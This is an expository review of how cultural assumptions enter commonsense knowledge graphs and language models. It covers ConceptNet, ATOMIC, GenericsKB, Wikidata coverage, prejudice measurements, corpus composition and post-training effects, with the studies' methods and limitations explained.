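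These differences were mainly in how strongly people held a preference, not in which option they preferred. The players were volunteers with internet access, and many were young, educated men, so the results don't show what whole countries think. The game also forced players to choose, so someone who thought a car should ignore people's ages couldn't say so directly.

Evidence about fairness is mixed. Participants in the Daily Nous discussion cite experiments in 15 small-scale societies that found large differences in what people expect from a fair division. They also cite the economist James Konow, who reports that people in different countries answer survey questions about fairness in very similar ways. The two findings may be compatible, because people who share a general principle, such as "those who contribute more deserve more", can disagree about what it requires in a particular case.

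### Customs that change what a sentence means

Differences are easiest to find in conventions, which affect both what people do and what they take others to mean. Huang and Yang (2023), in *Culturally Aware Natural Language Inference*, studied the effect on interpretation with a standard task from language research, in which someone reads one sentence and judges whether another is likely to be true as well.

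Huang and Yang wrote 900 short passages about everyday behaviour, mostly with the help of a language model, and three possible conclusions for each. They recruited 125 people in the United States and 35 in India through Amazon Mechanical Turk. At least five people rated each of the 2,700 pairs of passage and conclusion on a scale from "very likely false" to "very likely true". Huang and Yang then converted these ratings into three categories: the conclusion follows from the passage, conflicts with it, or does neither.

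In one passage, a customer left a waiter a tip. Where tipping is optional, as in India, this suggests that the customer liked the service. In the United States most customers tip anyway, so a tip is much weaker evidence of that. An American who mentions not leaving a tip is probably complaining, while an Indian may just be describing a meal.

In another passage, "she" did not wear white because Mona was the bride and Pia was her bridesmaid. An American reader will probably take "she" to be Pia, since Americans expect a bride to wear white. Indian brides traditionally wear bright colours, so an Indian reader could easily take "she" to be Mona. The grammar allows both readings, so readers rely on what they know about weddings.

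Such differences can also make a test unfair. A passage from an older dataset described a boy hitting a ball with a bat while others watched, and the dataset counted "he was playing baseball" as a correct conclusion. In India he would more likely be playing cricket.

Huang and Yang dropped about 30% of the pairs because neither the American nor the Indian group agreed strongly on an answer. The two groups gave different answers to about 30% of the rest. The researchers deliberately included many customs that they expected to differ, so this second figure doesn't measure how often Americans and Indians misunderstand each other. The Indian group was also small, and it had to represent a country whose customs often differ by region.

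Huang and Yang also collected ratings for 50 passages that were ambiguous for reasons unrelated to culture. The two groups differed on only about 10% of these, which suggests that customs were responsible for much of the disagreement on the other passages.

### Which judgements vary most

Conventions and some moral norms vary most between cultures. Judgements about whether someone knows something vary much less than Weinberg and colleagues' results suggested, and the evidence for a broad divide between Western and Eastern thinking is weak. It is less clear how much perception varies, because the results from Namibia conflict with much of the evidence on the Müller-Lyer illusion.

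This ranking is approximate, because nobody has measured all these judgements in the same people on the same scale. The studies that found the most similarity, such as those by Hall and colleagues and Klein and colleagues, relied heavily on students and online workers. Those that found large differences in morals and perception sampled people in small-scale societies and rural villages. Some of the apparent differences between kinds of judgement may therefore come from differences between the groups studied.

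That explanation is less likely for conventions. Huang and Yang's participants were all online workers who could read English, which should have made the two groups more alike than Americans and Indians in general, but the groups still drew different conclusions about tips and weddings. We should also expect conventions to vary more than perception, because people everywhere have similar eyes and see objects that behave in similar ways, but a society can choose almost any colour for a wedding dress, as long as its members know which one to expect.

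## How did cultural assumptions enter commonsense knowledge graphs?

The best-known commonsense knowledge graphs were meant to record everyday life in general. But contributors could only describe life as they knew it, so they entered local conventions in the same way as facts about lemons and gravity.

### Asking volunteers for the obvious

Someone who mentions buying groceries won't usually add that they paid with money, so a program that searches text for common sense will miss much of it. Havasi, Speer and Alonso (2007), in *ConceptNet 3*, use this example to explain why it helps to ask people directly. Open Mind Common Sense, which began in 2000, asked untrained volunteers to type statements into a website. By 2007 it had about 14,000 registered English-language contributors and more than 700,000 pieces of information.

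Some volunteers wrote statements freely, while others filled in blanks. Anacleto, in *Recognizing Cultural Differences on Food*, quotes the template "People ____ when they _____". Its subject is people in general, so it doesn't specify a culture. The statement "People eat salami when they drink beer" fits this template. Another volunteer wrote "You generally want a hot dog for lunch". Both statements may well be true of the people these volunteers knew.

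Researchers built the knowledge graph ConceptNet from these statements. A program compared each sentence with a list of patterns, so that "a pen is used for writing" would become a triple with the relation UsedFor. It then simplified the phrases by removing punctuation and minor words, reducing the remaining words to their stems and sorting the stems alphabetically. "An endangered species of plant" became "endang plant speci", and all phrases with the same result shared one entry. ConceptNet 3 kept a link from each triple to the original sentence, but readers can't tell from a sentence about "people" where those people live.

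Each triple also had a reliability score, which started at 1, rose when other volunteers entered the same statement or approved of it, and fell when they disapproved. The top English statement, that dogs are a kind of animal, came from 101 different people. This scoring is sensible for facts about dogs, but a custom's score depends on who uses the website. Suppose 90 Americans and 10 Indians each enter the usual colour of a wedding dress in their country. White gets a score of 90 and red gets 10, although each group is unanimous. If ten of the Americans then mark red as wrong, its score drops to zero, which ConceptNet 3 treated as unreliable.

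### A triple without a place

ConceptNet later grew far beyond the volunteers' statements. *ConceptNet 5.5* (Speer, Chin and Havasi, 2016) describes a version with over 21 million triples, most of them from the online dictionary Wiktionary, and at least 10,000 entries in each of 83 languages. The graph's 36 main relations were meant to work the same way in every language. For example, a Portuguese sentence saying that food is for eating has the same UsedFor relation as its English equivalent.

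Every word in ConceptNet 5.5 has a language code, which gives some information about its origin but doesn't identify a country. People speak Portuguese in both Brazil and Portugal, and English in the United States, India and Nigeria. The HasContext relation can link a word to a setting, but it can't restrict a particular triple to one country.

This matters because of what happens to a custom when someone stores it as a triple. An American volunteer who writes that wedding dresses are white has evidence for a limited claim:

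for most weddings *in community G*, the dress is white

The triple (wedding dress, HasProperty, white) has no slot for the cultural group G. A program that uses it will apply it to any wedding dress, including one in Delhi, though the volunteer may not have meant it as a universal claim. Adding (wedding dress, HasProperty, red) doesn't solve the problem, because the program still can't determine whether brides everywhere choose between the two colours or whether each colour is usual in a different country.

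Contributors could get around this by writing "Indian wedding dress", but people rarely label their own customs. An American would describe an American wedding dress as just a "wedding dress". Labels are therefore most likely to appear on customs that contributors find foreign, while the largest group's customs are entered without them. The result is a default bias, in which a program that looks up "wedding dress" finds the largest group's answer.

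Methods for filling gaps in a graph can spread cultural assumptions further. *Knowledge Completion for Generics using Guided Tensor Factorization* (2016) acknowledges that general statements can be "self-contradictory, due to cultural norms". It proposes inferring missing triples from similar things, since what is true of deer is probably true of reindeer. This is reasonable for animals, but weddings in two countries are also similar, so the same method could wrongly assign one country's wedding colour or dish to the other.

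### ATOMIC and GenericsKB

*ATOMIC* (Sap, Le Bras and colleagues, 2018) stores what people expect to happen before and after everyday events. To build it, Sap and colleagues collected about 24,000 short descriptions of events from stories, books and other English-language sources. They replaced the people in them with labels such as "PersonX", then asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk what PersonX probably wanted, needed or felt. Up to three workers answered each question, giving up to four answers each, which produced 877,000 triples. Sap and colleagues don't report where the workers lived, but they compare the pay with the US federal minimum wage.

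For the event "PersonX calls the police", one answer is that PersonX needs to dial 911. This is right in the United States, but the number is 999 in Britain and 112 in much of Europe. Other answers describe PersonX as "lawful" and "responsible", an evaluative norm that people who distrust their local police may not share. Replacing names with "PersonX" made the triples more general, as the researchers intended, but also removed any hint of where the person might live.

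*GenericsKB* contains whole sentences instead of triples. Bhakthavatsalam, Anastasiades and Clark (2020) started with 1.7 billion sentences and kept about 3.4 million. Over 90% of those came from text crawled in 2001 from .edu websites, which belong almost entirely to American colleges and universities. Nobody who wrote these pages was trying to describe common sense. The researchers also removed any text that wasn't in English.

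They then applied 27 rules to find generics, which are generalisations with no stated quantity, such as "tigers are striped". They also kept some sentences that begin with words like "most". One rule rejected any sentence containing "should" or "would". It would therefore reject a custom stated as a norm ("Guests should bring a gift") but could accept the same custom stated as a fact ("Guests bring gifts").

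Finally, paid workers judged whether 10,000 of the sentences expressed a "useful, general truth", and the researchers trained a program on their answers to score the rest. They wanted to remove sentences that make sense only in context, such as "Parking is illegal", which is true of some streets and not others. The truth of "Brides wear white" also depends on context, in this case the country, but nothing in the sentence indicates this. GenericsKB keeps the sentences before and after each entry, so a user can sometimes recover the context.

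People checked a sample from each of the three collections. In a 2002 study, judges rated three quarters of the Open Mind statements as largely true. Workers accepted 86% of the answers in ATOMIC, and two annotators accepted 85% of sentences from the best part of GenericsKB. Such checks catch nonsense well, but a checker can recognize a local custom only if they know that people elsewhere do things differently.

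### Comparing volunteers in three countries

Open Mind Common Sense also had sister projects in other languages. A Brazilian one began in 2005, and another, which *GlobalMind* describes, compared databases in several languages to find cultural differences automatically. Anacleto, Lieberman and colleagues (2006), in *Can Common Sense uncover cultural differences in computer applications?*, used statements from Brazil, Mexico and the United States to see whether the differences would show up. They chose food because it came up so often. These are some of the most common answers:

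| | Brazil | Mexico | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunch time | 11:30–13:00 | 14:00–16:00 | 12:00–14:00 |
| Dinner time | 18:30–20:00 | 20:00–21:00 | 18:00–19:00 |
| Breakfast | bread | tamales, eggs with hot sauce | pancakes, bagels |
| Dinner | rice and beans, soup, salad, sandwich | tamales and atole, quesadillas, coffee and cookies, bread with beans | steak and eggs, baked chicken, clam chowder, mashed potatoes |
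| Christmas food | turkey, pork, lamb | romeritos, codfish, spaghetti | cranberry sauce, pineapple salad, frozen Christmas pudding |

If a graph combined these answers without the countries, it would put lunch anywhere between 11:30 and 16:00. That range is too wide to be much use, and it omits the difference between countries: a Brazilian might eat lunch at noon, but lunch in Mexico starts at 14:00.

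The times are probably more reliable than the dishes. Anacleto and colleagues don't report how many volunteers gave each answer, and they describe the answers as plausible rather than completely accurate. What volunteers leave out is also weak evidence about what people do. The American Christmas list has no meat, which the researchers take as a sign that Americans prefer sweet dishes at Christmas, but more likely nobody happened to type in turkey or ham. Anacleto's later paper similarly infers that Mexicans and Americans are happy with only drinks at a party, because the volunteers had listed no food.

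That paper also found age differences within Brazil. Contributors aged 13 to 27 described food in single words such as "rice" and "meat", while those over 60 used phrases such as "chicken with spice dressing". Marking a triple "Brazil" would therefore still leave out some variation within the country.

### How the program found differences

Anacleto and colleagues built an email program that warned users about possible misunderstandings with people in other countries. They illustrate its eight-step procedure with a message inviting someone to dinner.

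The program picked out the main words of the message, including "dinner". It looked these up in a general network, built from the main Open Mind collection, to find related ideas such as lunch, meal and salad. It then looked up all of these terms in the separate national networks. In the Mexican network, for example, dinner was a light meal eaten between 8 and 9 pm, while in the American one it was a heavy meal eaten between 6 and 7.

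Next, the program scored the similarity of the entries from 0 to 1 and searched for pairs that matched in everything except one term. Suppose the Brazilian network lists dinner as a heavy meal and the Mexican network lists lunch as one. The relation and one term are the same, so the two remaining terms, dinner and lunch, form an analogy. Finally, the program ranked the results and turned the best ones into English sentences, such as "Dinner is for Brazilians what lunch is for Mexicans".

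Anacleto and colleagues used the general network as the standard for comparison because it was their largest and most diverse collection, though they admitted that it had "some cultural bias" itself. Early in the procedure, this network determined which ideas counted as related to dinner. If its mostly English-speaking contributors had never connected dinner with *merienda*, a light meal in Mexico, the program might never have looked up *merienda* in the Mexican network and could have missed the difference.

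The researchers hoped eventually to build a "worldwide" knowledge base by removing every culturally specific statement, but to identify those statements they would first need good collections from many other cultures. Language was another limitation. The Mexican statements were already in English, which suggests that they came from an unusual group of Mexicans, and the researchers translated the Brazilian ones loosely from Portuguese.

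The program's messages named the country again, but they overstated the evidence. For example, "Mexicans think that dinner is coffee and cookies" attributes to a whole nation something that perhaps a few volunteers had typed. Anacleto and colleagues ran no formal user tests, but informal feedback suggested that the messages were often inaccurate and occasionally helpful.

### Six rituals in the United States and India

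In *Toward an Atlas of Cultural Commonsense for Machine Reasoning*, Acharya, Talamadupula and Finlayson (2020) recorded people's nationality before asking them about customs. They adapted ATOMIC's questions to six rituals that exist in most societies: births, coming of age, weddings, funerals, birthdays and New Year. They collected 77 responses, 39 from Americans and 38 from Indians, mostly through Mechanical Turk.

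Americans said that a wedding lasts a few hours and has fewer than 100 guests, while Indians said that it lasts several days and has several hundred guests. Americans said that a funeral takes a few hours, while Indians said that it takes 13 days. When asked who matters most at a wedding after the couple, Americans named the bride's mother and Indians named the groom's mother. Americans also listed the doctor among the important people at a birth, while Indians listed the family.

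The gap between the funerals may arise partly because people interpret the question differently. An American probably thinks of the ceremony, while a Hindu may include the days of mourning rites that follow. If so, the two groups differ on what the word "funeral" covers as well as on what happens at one. A graph with a single entry for "funeral" would hide both differences.

Acharya and colleagues had as few as five responses per ritual from each country, so they didn't attempt a statistical analysis. The Indian sample was also unusual, because 17 people gave Tamil as their native language and only seven gave Hindi, which is much more widely spoken in India. The study is more useful for showing that a knowledge graph can easily record which country an answer came from. In the researchers' graph of answers about weddings, one colour marks what Indians said, another what Americans said, and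 a third what both said.

### Measuring prejudice in the graphs

Volunteers and web pages also supplied opinions about groups of people. In *Lawyers are Dishonest?*, Mehrabi, Zhou and colleagues (2021) found triples in ConceptNet that link lawyers to dishonesty and churches to brainwashing, and a sentence in GenericsKB that describes Chinese people as very reclusive. To find out how common such statements are, they searched both collections for 329 words for groups defined by origin, religion, gender or profession. The search returned over 100,000 triples from ConceptNet, which they turned into sentences, and about 30,000 sentences from the higher-quality subset of GenericsKB.

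Their first measure, overgeneralisation, is the percentage of statements about a group that are negative:

O⁻(group) = 100 × negative statements about the group / all statements about the group

If 12 of 300 statements about lawyers are negative, for example, the score is 4. O⁺ is the equivalent score for positive statements, included because Mehrabi and colleagues also object to favouritism, as in "British people are brilliant".

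The second measure, disparity, is how much groups differ from each other. It is the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of either the number of statements per group or the overgeneralisation scores. A large variance in the number of statements indicates a coverage gap, and a large variance in the negative scores means the collection portrays some groups much more negatively than others.

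Two programs classified the 130,000 statements, which were too many for people to read. One measured sentiment, meaning how positive or negative the wording is, and the other measured regard, meaning the attitude a sentence expresses towards the group. The researchers hid the group's name from both programs in case the programs were themselves biased. They also had people label more than 4,500 of the statements as a check. The first column of numbers gives the share of statements that each program classed as either positive or negative.

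| Collection and program | Positive or negative | Agreement with people's labels | Share of "prejudice" results that people confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptNet, sentiment | 4.5% | 83% | 53% |
| ConceptNet, regard | 3.4% | 75% | 34% |
| GenericsKB, sentiment | 36.5% | 70% | 54% |
| GenericsKB, regard | 38.6% | 61% | 33% |

The first column is not a reliable rate of prejudice, because people agreed only about a third of the time when the regard program classed a statement as prejudiced (last column). They also didn't agree very well with each other. The first column includes praise too, and many of the statements it counts may be true. A sentence about surgeons saving lives would probably count as positive, and "some lawyers are dishonest" as negative, although the second sentence makes no claim about lawyers in general.

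The difference between the two collections is large enough that some of it is probably real. But some of it may arise because GenericsKB contains full sentences, which have more room for an emotional word than a triple like (lawyer, RelatedTo, dishonest).

Mistakes by the programs less easily explain the differences between groups, unless the programs make more mistakes about some groups than others. Groups' negative regard scores typically differed from the mean by about 15 percentage points in GenericsKB (a variance of 238) and about 3 points in ConceptNet. "Muslim" had an especially high share of negative statements. The number of statements per group ranged from none to thousands, so there were gaps in coverage as well as prejudice. These measures can't settle whether a system should store generics about groups at all, which is partly an ethical question.

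### From the graph to a model

Mehrabi and colleagues then tested whether COMeT, a language model trained further on ConceptNet's triples to generate new ones, has the same faults. It produced ten triples for each pairing of the 329 groups with 34 relations, or about 112,000 in total. These included claims that Mexicans cause poverty and Muslims cause terrorism. On average, about 25% of the triples about religious groups had negative regard. Negative regard reached 60% for some religious groups in the output of a story-writing model trained on both ConceptNet and ATOMIC.

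These results don't show how much of the prejudice came from the graph. Both models began as general language models trained on large amounts of ordinary text, and Mehrabi and colleagues didn't test them before the extra training.

To reduce the prejudice, the researchers removed every triple that either program had classed as positive or negative, and retrained COMeT on the rest. The share of its output with neutral regard rose only from 78.2% to 78.6%, and the share with neutral sentiment only from 62.6% to 63.2%. Human raters saw a bigger improvement, from 55.8% neutral to 60.5%. If the removed triples had been the main source of the prejudice, the effect should have been larger. Either the programs missed many of the harmful triples, or much of the prejudice came from the text that the original model had learned from.

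Filtering also lowered the raters' quality score, which reflects whether the generated triples are valid, from 55.8 to 49.9. This is unsurprising, because a filter based only on tone will remove true statements along with prejudiced ones. Training on ConceptNet doesn't always make bias worse. Mehrabi and colleagues cite earlier work in which word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words) were less biased when they came from ConceptNet than from other sources.

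### Who and what Wikidata covers

Wikidata is a free, volunteer-edited knowledge graph that supplies structured data to Wikipedia. It mostly holds encyclopedic facts, but its citizenship records show how uneven volunteer contributions can be. In August 2026 it had entries for about 6.5 million people. Kronk (2026), in *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata*, found that Western Europe and North America accounted for about 53% of the citizenship statements, compared with 14% of the world's population. Norway alone accounted for 3.4%, although fewer than one person in a thousand is Norwegian. Of the people with entries, 88% had descriptions in English, 8% in Hindi and 2% in Swahili.

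Only 38% of the entries gave a citizenship, so the true shares could be different. Many entries are also about people who died long ago, so today's population is an imperfect comparison. *Filling in the Blanks?* (2025), a review of research on gaps in Wikidata, calls the evidence for a cultural gap "somewhat ambiguous". But it reports that Western artists had about four times as many statements as non-Western artists, and Western artworks nine times as many as non-Western artworks. These ratios are better evidence of a gap because they compare people and works that editors had already decided to include.

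Uneven records can also affect what programs infer from them. In *Social Biases in Knowledge Representations of Wikidata*, Das, Soni and colleagues (2025) had programs predict the occupations of people from 21 countries and regions, then compared the accuracy for men and women, and for young and old. The pattern of errors separated richer countries from poorer ones with all four methods they tried. This could reflect differences in working life, in whom Wikidata's editors write about, or both.

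*What are Foundation Models Cooking in the Post-Soviet World?* (2025) searched Wikidata for dishes with a known country of origin and found 676 in Russian and 415 in Ukrainian. In each language, fewer than a fifth of these dishes came from post-Soviet countries. Adding a language to a graph therefore doesn't guarantee that the graph will cover the everyday life of its speakers.

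## Why does a language model treat one culture as the default?

People who ask a language model about weddings or mealtimes seldom mention their country. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) compared eight models' answers with those typical of several countries when the prompt named no culture. Overall, the models' answers were closest to those typical of the United States, even though the models included DeepSeek-V3.1 from China and Mistral Large from France.

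Several stages of building a model could lead it to treat one culture as the default. Experiments have shown that changing the training corpus or the post-training can change a model's cultural knowledge or opinions, but they involved image models and political questions, not customs such as wedding dress. Researchers have mostly studied the other possible causes by comparing finished models or corpora, which makes it hard to separate one cause from another.

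### From an uneven mixture to a single answer

When a question names no culture, we can think of the model's answer as a weighted average over all the cultures c that the question might be about:

P(answer | question) = Σ_c P(c | question) × P(answer | question, c)

The first term after the sum sign is the weight of a culture, meaning how likely the question is to be about it. The second is the probability of the answer in that culture.

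Suppose someone asks what colour a wedding dress is, and there are only two cultures. The first has a weight of 0.7 and "white" has a probability of 0.95 there. The second has a weight of 0.3 and "white" has a probability of 0.05. Then:

P(white) = 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.68

If red is the only other answer, its probability is 0.32. A model that picks answers at random in these proportions will answer "red" about a third of the time. But a model that always returns its most likely answer will return "white" every time, so the answers won't reflect the second culture's 30% share of the weights. Many systems fall in between, because developers can adjust how strongly a model favours likely words. For example, squaring both probabilities and rescaling them to add up to one raises "white" from 68% to 82%.

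A culture can become the default without most of the weight. Suppose the United States has a weight of 0.4 and six other countries have 0.1 each. If all seven eat dinner at different times, the American time is the most likely answer, at 40%. But if the other six all measure temperature in Celsius, Celsius is more likely than Fahrenheit, at 60% to 40%. This could explain why Miao and colleagues found that models named the United States most often when they guessed a country, yet tended to use metric units.

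The model's answer to one question also affects its answer to the next. Once the model has written "white" in the wedding example, the probability that it is describing the first culture rises from 0.7 to 0.665/0.68, or about 0.98. If the user then asks about the food, the model will almost certainly describe a meal from the first culture.

This description is simplified. A language model doesn't contain a weighted list of cultures, and the weights needn't match the cultures' shares of the corpus, since the wording of a question can shift them. The formula also treats the answer as a single choice, whereas a real model can respond with both colours or with a question about which country the user means. Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, reviews evidence that models tend to narrow their answers. When a prompt leaves details open, their responses disproportionately describe majority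 groups, and models trained separately by different developers often produce similar responses.

### What the corpus contains

Many corpora are built from Common Crawl, a free archive of more than 300 billion web pages. English usually accounts for nearly half of each month's pages, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026). This is about the same as its share of the whole web, where W3Techs (2026) found English on 49.7% of the websites whose language it could identify and Spanish on 6.1%. The organisation behind Common Crawl considers English overrepresented, and in December 2024 it started a project with speakers of other languages to address this.

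It is harder to tell which countries the pages come from. Common Crawl assigns them to continents by the ending of the web address, such as .de for Germany. In 2026, about 30% of pages had a European ending, 9% an Asian one and 3% a South American one. Only 0.6% had an African ending, although Africa has almost a fifth of the world's people. North America's share of 1.6% is an underestimate, because most American sites use endings such as .com, which people anywhere can register. Pages ending in .com or .net made up 45% of the total, and their addresses alone don't show where they come from.

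Captions in large image collections give a rough idea of the American share of training data. *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026) matched the captions it could to countries. The United States came first in four collections, with 14% to 21% of the matched captions. In a fifth it came just behind Iceland, perhaps because of repeated content. If text corpora are similar, the United States is usually the largest single source but well short of a majority. That would be enough to make it the default on questions where other countries disagree with each other.

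*How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) compared how often 1,813 pairs of American and British forms, such as "color" and "colour", appeared in six corpora. American spellings made up 73% of the total in Wikipedia, 75% in the web corpus C4 and 87% in a collection of books. The remaining 13% to 27% has to cover India, Nigeria and Australia as well as Britain, since British conventions are established there too. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that C4 also contains a great deal of American news. C4's multilingual version has 2.7 trillion tokens of English but only 600,000 of Javanese, a language with tens of millions of speakers.

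Developers can make the imbalance worse when they choose which text to train on. Nayeem and Rafiei report that English made up about 93% of the training text for OpenAI's GPT-3 and 90% for Meta's Llama 2, far more than its share of the web. Those models date from 2020 and 2023, and developers often keep newer training data secret.

Developers also use programs called quality filters to discard text they expect to be of little use. Some of the 16 filters that *Data Caricatures* (2025) describes score a page by how much it resembles Wikipedia. Developers can also apply English standards of quality to other languages. For example, *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) adapts filters built for English to select text in many other languages. Quality filters also don't reliably remove prejudice. In *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025), one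 quality filter removed 45% of all sentences but kept 69% of those that other filters had flagged as harmful.

The best experimental evidence on filtering comes from models trained on images and captions. *FineVision* (2025) cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers kept only the English captions. The resulting model did worse on other cultures and on images from poorer groups, but scored higher on tests centred on Western countries. A developer who looked only at those tests would have concluded that the filter improved the model.

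However, training a model on more text from a culture doesn't always move it towards that culture's values. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) found that AceGPT-7B, a version of Llama 2 with further training on Arabic, had not moved towards Arab values. Three Chinese models in the Qwen2.5 family, which were trained on a lot of Chinese text, also gave answers typical of societies that value self-expression, as Western ones generally do. The paper suggests that the test, which consisted of ten survey questions in English, may explain these results.

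This result is weak evidence against the corpus explanation, because most of AceGPT's training data came from Llama 2's overwhelmingly English corpus, and a question in English may favour Western answers whatever else a model was trained on. But it does show that a developer can't assume that adding text in a language will make a model reflect its speakers' values.

### What people leave unwritten

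Even a corpus with equal amounts of text from every country would give a distorted picture of daily life, because text doesn't usually describe cultural and social common sense, as Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe note in *mCSQA* (2024). Researchers call this reporting bias. A bride's sister has no reason to tell her friends that the dress was the usual colour, but a foreign guest might mention it.

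Outsiders can therefore write most of what the corpus contains about a custom. Suppose 10,000 Indians and 1,000 foreign visitors write about Indian weddings in English. If 1% of the Indians and 50% of the visitors mention that the bride's dress was red, the corpus will contain 100 mentions by Indians and 500 by visitors. As with ConceptNet's contributors, the visitors are also more likely than the locals to label the custom as Indian, so a model trained on this text will learn to associate red with Indian brides, but not necessarily with brides in general. This would explain how a model can know that Japanese pumpkins are green and still answer "orange" when asked in Japanese about pumpkins in general.

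Liu, Samir and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Is It Bad to Work All the Time?* that a model's knowledge of other cultures is more prone to stereotypes because the model learns about the world largely from Western web users. They add that a model learns from many people's writing as one stream of unattributed text, so its answers seem to come from no particular viewpoint.

In one experiment, people from China, India, Iran and the United States read plots of films from their own country and wrote down social norms that the stories brought to mind. OpenAI's GPT-4o did the same. Other people from each country rated the model's norms about as accurate as the human ones, but less specific to the culture. This may be because people rarely write down the finer points of their own customs, but post-training that discourages stereotypes could also make a model stick to safe generalities. The experiment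 can't distinguish between these explanations.

Reporting bias, the tendency to leave the obvious unstated, is a plausible cause, but the evidence for its role in cultural defaults is indirect. It also doesn't obviously favour American customs, since Americans are more likely to mention the colour of a wedding dress if it was black than if it was white. Reporting bias explains why outsiders may write much of what a model learns about a culture, but not, by itself, which culture the model will treat as normal.

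### One language, many countries

The language of a question affects the weights in the formula. A question in Japanese is strong evidence that the person asking is from Japan, while a question in English could come from Ohio, Lagos or Mumbai. In *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026), Japan was the most common country in Japanese image captions, while English captions overrepresented the United States, Britain and Canada.

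Asking a language model a question in Arabic doesn't reliably produce an answer that fits Arab culture. In *Having Beer after Prayer?*, Naous, Ryan and colleagues (2023) collected 628 Arabic prompts from Twitter posts, along with about 20,000 names of people, dishes, drinks, places and other things associated with either Arab or Western culture. One of their examples is about going for a drink after Islamic prayer. In the Arab world this usually means coffee or tea, but models suggested alcohol.

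One study measured this bias by leaving a blank in each prompt and comparing the probabilities that a model gave to Arab and Western items that could fill it. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the Western item was more likely. With 50 Arab and 50 Western dishes there are 2,500 pairs, so a model that favours the Western dish in 1,000 of them scores 40%. On the 250 prompts whose context suited only Arab items, a good model should score close to zero, but the 16 models tested mostly scored between 40% and 60%.

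Naous and colleagues interpret these scores as a preference for Western items. But a model that chose at random would score about 50%, so the scores are better evidence that the models ignored the context than that they preferred Western items. Ignoring the context is still a serious fault, because the prompts made the culture clear. Models trained only on Arabic text had the same fault, although most multilingual models scored higher.

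The researchers then looked for the source in six Arabic corpora. They trained a simple model on each one to predict every word from the three before it, then gave these models the same test. Arabic Wikipedia produced the most Western answers, followed by international news and web pages. Local news and tweets produced the least Western answers. Many Arabic Wikipedia articles are about Western subjects, and Naous and colleagues suggest that much of the Arabic on the web is machine-translated from languages such as English. Filters that select Wikipedia-like pages are therefore a concern even when every page is in Arabic. These results are fairly direct evidence that the choice of corpus matters, though a large model may not behave like one that uses only the three previous words.

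Naous and colleagues also asked the models for stories about characters with Arab or Western names. The word "poor" appeared more often in the stories about Arab characters, and "wealthy" more often in those about Western characters. This is closer to prejudice than to treating one culture as the default, because the name in the prompt already indicates the character's culture.

A later study found that some of what looks like cultural bias comes from the Arabic language itself. Naous and Xu (2025), in *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, tested the same names and sentences in both Arabic and English. The model had to read a short text and pick out the place, person or dish that it mentioned. These are the results for Meta's Llama 3.3 on two kinds of name:

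| | Arab names | Western names |
|---|---|---|
| Places, in Arabic | 81% | 96% |
| Places, in English | 99% | 100% |
| Women's names, in Arabic | 63% | 77% |
| Women's names, in English | 100% | 99% |

Many Arab names are also ordinary Arabic words. This explains the gap better than the model simply being less familiar with Arab places and names, because the gap almost disappeared in English. The name of the dish *makloube*, for example, also means "flipped", while "lasagna" has no second meaning in either language. On common Arab place names, even the largest models got only about 70% right when the name had several meanings, compared with nearly 90% when it had one.

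Surprisingly, the models did worst on some of the names that appear most often in Arabic text. Accuracy was best for names that occurred between about 1,000 and 100,000 times in a large corpus, and fell for those that occurred more than a million times. Most occurrences of these very common names probably don't refer to the place or dish. Names can also be confused with words in other languages written in Arabic script. For instance, the name of the Moroccan town Ouazzane looks like a Farsi word for weight.

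Dividing text into tokens is another part of the problem. Very common words usually get their own token, so the model receives the same token whether a writer means the dish or the adjective. Naous and Xu found the lowest accuracy on names with a single token, especially in models with very large Arabic vocabularies. The comparison of Arabic with English is well controlled, because the names and sentences were the same. The results on word meanings and tokens are correlations, though, and names with several meanings may differ from other names in other ways.

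Translation can also hide cultural knowledge. Japanese has several words for "I", and one question in Sakai and colleagues' test is which of them old people use. All of them become "I" in English, so the translated question is impossible to answer. Similarly, "bake", "roast" and "grill" all become one verb in Japanese. A corpus that relies on translated text will therefore lack some of what native speakers know.

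### What post-training changes

In post-training, a model usually learns first from examples of good answers. Then people, or another model, compare pairs of answers, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. Both steps depend on what somebody considers a good answer.

*Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) compared nine models from before, during and after post-training. It measured how closely each model's answers to 245 survey questions matched those of people in each of seven countries. The table shows how much more Llama 2 agreed with the United States than with three other countries, in percentage points, before and after post-training.

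| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 0.3 | 4.5 |
| China | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| Nigeria | −2.5 | 3.5 |

The other models changed in similar ways, and all of them went from agreeing more with Nigeria to agreeing more with the United States. The changes were small. Agreement with the United States hardly changed relative to agreement with Germany, Australia and Brazil, so the shift was not specifically towards American opinions.

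Post-training also widened a coverage gap between varieties of English. Ryan and colleagues gave models transcripts of a guessing game played by speakers of American, Indian and Nigerian English, and asked them to guess the secret word. Before post-training, the models guessed correctly only about 5% to 8% of the time for all three varieties. In one case, the first step of post-training raised accuracy by 29 percentage points for American English, 20 for Nigerian and 15 for Indian.

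Human raters may influence which culture a language model treats as the default, though sometimes only indirectly. Ryan and colleagues note that OpenAI's raters for an influential 2022 model were mostly English speakers from the United States and Southeast Asia, and that most later collections of human ratings don't report who the raters were. But three of the four chat models they studied had learned from GPT-4's ratings instead of people's, so the nationality of human raters could have affected those three only through whatever GPT-4 had learned from its own raters.

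A biased reward model, the program that scores answers during post-training, doesn't always produce a biased language model. Ryan and colleagues had a reward model rate statements about countries, such as which has the best flag. Its ranking of countries correlated closely (0.93) with Americans' opinions in a 2017 Gallup poll. Yet the language model trained with it didn't end up with this ranking and remained much like the model it started from. The researchers think this is because its post-training didn't include such questions.

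Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, found a larger effect when models judged international disputes. They gave seven models, before and after post-training, short descriptions of conflicts between two countries and asked which country had acted more justifiably. Before post-training, most models were close to neutral. Afterwards, six of the seven had moved in the direction expected from their developers' location, with the Western models becoming less favourable to China and three of the four Chinese models becoming more favourable. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 went from roughly even odds of siding with China to about 18 to 1.

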